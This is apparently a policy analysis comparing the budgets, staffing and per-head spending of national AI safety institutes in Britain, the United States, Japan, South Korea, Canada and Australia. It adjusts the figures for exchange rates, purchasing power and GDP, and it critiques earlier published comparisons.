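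CSIS wrote its comparison just before the international network's first meeting in November 2024. It found that most institutes had annual budgets of around $10 million, and treated Britain, with about £50 million, as an exception. The comparison was reasonable at the time, but it predates both of J-AISI's supplementary budgets. CSIS thought that a US request for another $47.7 million in fiscal 2025, for its institute and other AI work, could raise the average considerably, but Congress never approved a new amount for the institute for that year.

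*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a Centre for Future Generations brief from about September 2024, contains two versions of the British figure. Its table lists £100 million with "funding secured until 2030". Further down, it describes more than £100 million of initial investment and a separate commitment to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030. The second version is correct. Spreading the table's £100 million over the seven years from 2023 gives about £14 million a year, less than a third of CSIS's estimate. The brief lists Japan's funding as "unclear" and leaves out South Korea for lack of detail.

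The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took the totals in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024) from that brief. It improved on them by converting everything to dollars and calculating annual amounts, although it had to assume a five-year period for the European Union. It judged American funding "middling at best" even on an annual basis.

The group also compared each institute's funding with private investment in AI in the same country. This is a sensible measure of whether a government's spending on safety keeps up with its industry, and the United States scores poorly because it has by far the most private investment. But a country with very few AI companies can score well even if its institute is too small to test even one frontier model.

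### American ratios and an Australian argument

Two ratios from 2026 differ, but each is correct for the budget figures behind it. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. It used the $10 million from Congress, and eight times that is $80 million, or £60 million, the British plan for 2026–27. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times US CAISI's funding. It added half of a two-year loan to the money from Congress, for a total of $15 million. The £66 million that Britain planned for 2025–26 is about $88 million, or 5.9 times as much.

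*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress who wanted more money for NIST, lists $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for US CAISI. Mistaking the $55 million for the institute's budget would cut the British lead to only 1.6 to one.

Australian politicians had a similar argument in 2026. *AI on a budget*, by Dudley-Nicholson, reports that David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why the country's new AI safety institute would receive so much less than Britain's and Canada's. She gives A$29.9 million over four years for Australia, $120 million a year for Britain and $50 million over five years for Canada. The British figure is apparently £60 million converted into Australian dollars. The Canadian figure seems to be in Canadian dollars, but the two currencies are close enough in value that this makes little difference.

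The periods covered matter far more. Australia's yearly average of A$7.5 million is a sixteenth of the British amount, although at first sight Australia appears to have a quarter. The A$3.5 million for the institute's first financial year is about a thirty-fourth. Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, defended the institute's capability and expected it to grow. He pointed out that it would sit inside a government department like its British and Canadian counterparts. He was right about that, but it does not narrow the funding gap. In Australia, as in Japan, the British institute has become the benchmark for how much funding a serious institute needs.

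### Putting the sums on one basis

The recalculation below uses the Cabinet Office's rates of ¥150 to the dollar and ¥200 to the pound, which make a pound worth $1.33. For Canada it uses CSIS's rate of about C$1.39 to the US dollar, and for Korea about 1,430 won to the US dollar, the rate implied by MLex's conversion of the national AI budget. To get annual figures, it divides multi-year totals by the number of years they cover and scales the Japanese supplements from 15 months to 12. Each amount per head uses the staff count closest in date to the funding figure.

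The last rule prevents the common error of dividing a budget by a headcount from a different year. US CAISI's $15 million for fiscal 2026 comes to $500,000 per person if divided by the 30 people it had in 2024, but $250,000 if divided by the 60 it had in March 2026.

J-AISI shows how little an amount per head can mean without an explanation:

- ¥380 million over 31 people is about ¥12 million each, or just under ¥10 million a year.
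- ¥8.8 billion over the same 31 people is about ¥284 million each, or ¥227 million a year.
- ¥8.8 billion over the planned 60 people is about ¥147 million each, or ¥117 million a year.

The first result is about the size of a salary, but part of J-AISI's money went to contractors, so IPA must have paid at least some of the staff from other funds. The other two are far larger than any salary at J-AISI, since even ¥117 million is almost six times the top of its specialist pay scale. Dividing the programme's funding by J-AISI's staff mostly measures how much of the work is done by people outside its staff.

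| Institute | Money per year | What the money is | Staff | Money per head per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI, 2025 | $2 million | One-off supplement, possibly without salaries | 31 (April 2026) | $65,000 |
| J-AISI, 2026 | $47 million; $23 million if half goes elsewhere | One-off supplement for a programme that includes AIST | 31 (April 2026); 60 planned by March 2027 | $0.8 million to $1.5 million; half that on the lower amount |
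| Korea AISI | $7 million to $14 million, unconfirmed | Origin unknown | 8 (November 2024); about 30 planned | No reliable figure |
| UK AISI | $88 million in 2025–26, $80 million in 2026–27 | Planned budget, without public supercomputers | About 200 (March 2026) | $400,000 to $440,000 |
| US CAISI | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | Maximum from Congress for fiscal 2026, plus temporary money | About 60 (March 2026) | $170,000 to $250,000 |
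| Canadian CAISI | $7 million | Average of a five-year promise | No figure | No figure |

The Korean cell is empty because the budget is unconfirmed and the staffing figure is a target from 2024. Dividing one by the other would give between $230,000 and $470,000 per employee, which readers could mistake for a figure as reliable as the British one. For Canada, a second C$50 million over five years would raise the annual average to about $14 million if it covered the same period as the first, but the government may have announced the same money twice.

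J-AISI's second place in 2026 is fairly secure. At ¥180 to the dollar, its programme would still be worth $39 million a year. The institute would fall behind US CAISI's $15 million only if it received less than a third of the ¥8.8 billion. Its last place in 2025 is also fairly secure. The government budgeted ¥600 million for AI safety that year, much of it for other work. Adding all of that would bring J-AISI to $6 million, still below the Canadian average.

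The gap between the two budgets is harder to predict after March 2027. J-AISI's supplementary money ends then, just before Britain may begin spending the additional £120 million that the Treasury announced in October. If that money is spread over three years, UK AISI would have about $133 million a year. J-AISI would need a third large supplement, or a much bigger regular grant, to stay as close to UK AISI's budget as it is now.

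### Money per head and the cost of an employee

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000. US CAISI has at most $250,000 for each of its people, so it can have very little left for outside work.

At an assumed cost of £150,000 per person, staff would take up slightly less than half of UK AISI's 2025–26 budget of £330,000 per head, leaving money for grants, contracts and computing. J-AISI's programme funding per head is 8 to 15 times an assumed staff cost of ¥15 million. This high figure is not evidence that its evaluators are well paid, because J-AISI received a large budget before it had enough staff to spend it on.

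### Purchasing power and GDP

Exchange rates can understate what an institute can buy at home. The next table uses rough purchasing-power rates of ¥95, £0.70, C$1.20 and 800 won to the dollar. It also compares each budget with the country's GDP, rounded to $31 trillion for the United States, $4.3 trillion for Japan, $4 trillion for Britain, $2.3 trillion for Canada and $1.9 trillion for South Korea.

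| Institute | At exchange rates | At purchasing power | Per $1 trillion of GDP, at exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | $80–88 million | $86–94 million | $20–22 million |
| J-AISI, 2026 | $47 million | $74 million | $11 million |
| US CAISI | $10–15 million | $10–15 million | $0.3–0.5 million |
| Korea AISI (unconfirmed) | $7–14 million | $13–25 million | $4–7 million |
| Canadian CAISI | $7 million | $8 million | $3 million |

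Adjusted for purchasing power, J-AISI's budget comes close to UK AISI's, and Korea AISI's may exceed US CAISI's. The adjustment suits spending on local salaries and contractors. It works badly for advanced chips and cloud computing, which cost roughly the same everywhere, and for the salaries of the few researchers who could take a job in San Francisco instead. J-AISI's real position is probably somewhere between the two columns.

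Dividing the budgets by GDP changes the order much more. US CAISI drops to last place, and Britain spends at least 40 times as much as the United States relative to the size of its economy. Even J-AISI's ¥380 million, about $0.5 million per trillion dollars of GDP, was roughly the same share as the American budget. The United States would have to spend well over $600 million a year to match Britain's share.

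IFP made a similar calculation with government budgets and got $850 million, but the result depends heavily on what counts as the government's budget. If British public spending is about £1.3 trillion and American federal spending about $7 trillion, the result is closer to $350 million, so IFP presumably used a narrower British total.

Congress has been discussing much smaller amounts. Roll Call reported that the bill the House science committee advanced in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that limits how much such a bill can authorise. With $100 million, US CAISI would have more money than UK AISI's current plan provides,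 but relative to GDP it would only match Canada's institute.

An institute's budget as a share of GDP is a fair measure of how much effort its government makes, but a poor measure of what the institute can do. A thorough test of a frontier model takes about the same number of people and computers in Ottawa as in Washington, despite the larger US economy, so the unadjusted amounts are a better guide to testing capacity.

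### Technical staff only

J-AISI drops in the ranking again when only technical staff are counted. UK AISI has more than 100 and US CAISI has at most about 55. If half of J-AISI's staff were technical, as at UK AISI, it would have had about 16 in April 2026. US CAISI therefore probably has more people who can test a model than J-AISI does, although it has less than a third of the money in J-AISI's programme.

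Dividing the budgets by technical staff gives a very different order. J-AISI has about $2.9 million a year for each of its 16 technical staff, UK AISI has $800,000 to $880,000 for each of its 100, and US CAISI has roughly $180,000 to $270,000 for each of its 55. J-AISI comes first only because it has so few technical staff. If it hired 30 more evaluators from the same budget, its capacity would roughly triple, but its budget per technical employee would fall by about two thirds.
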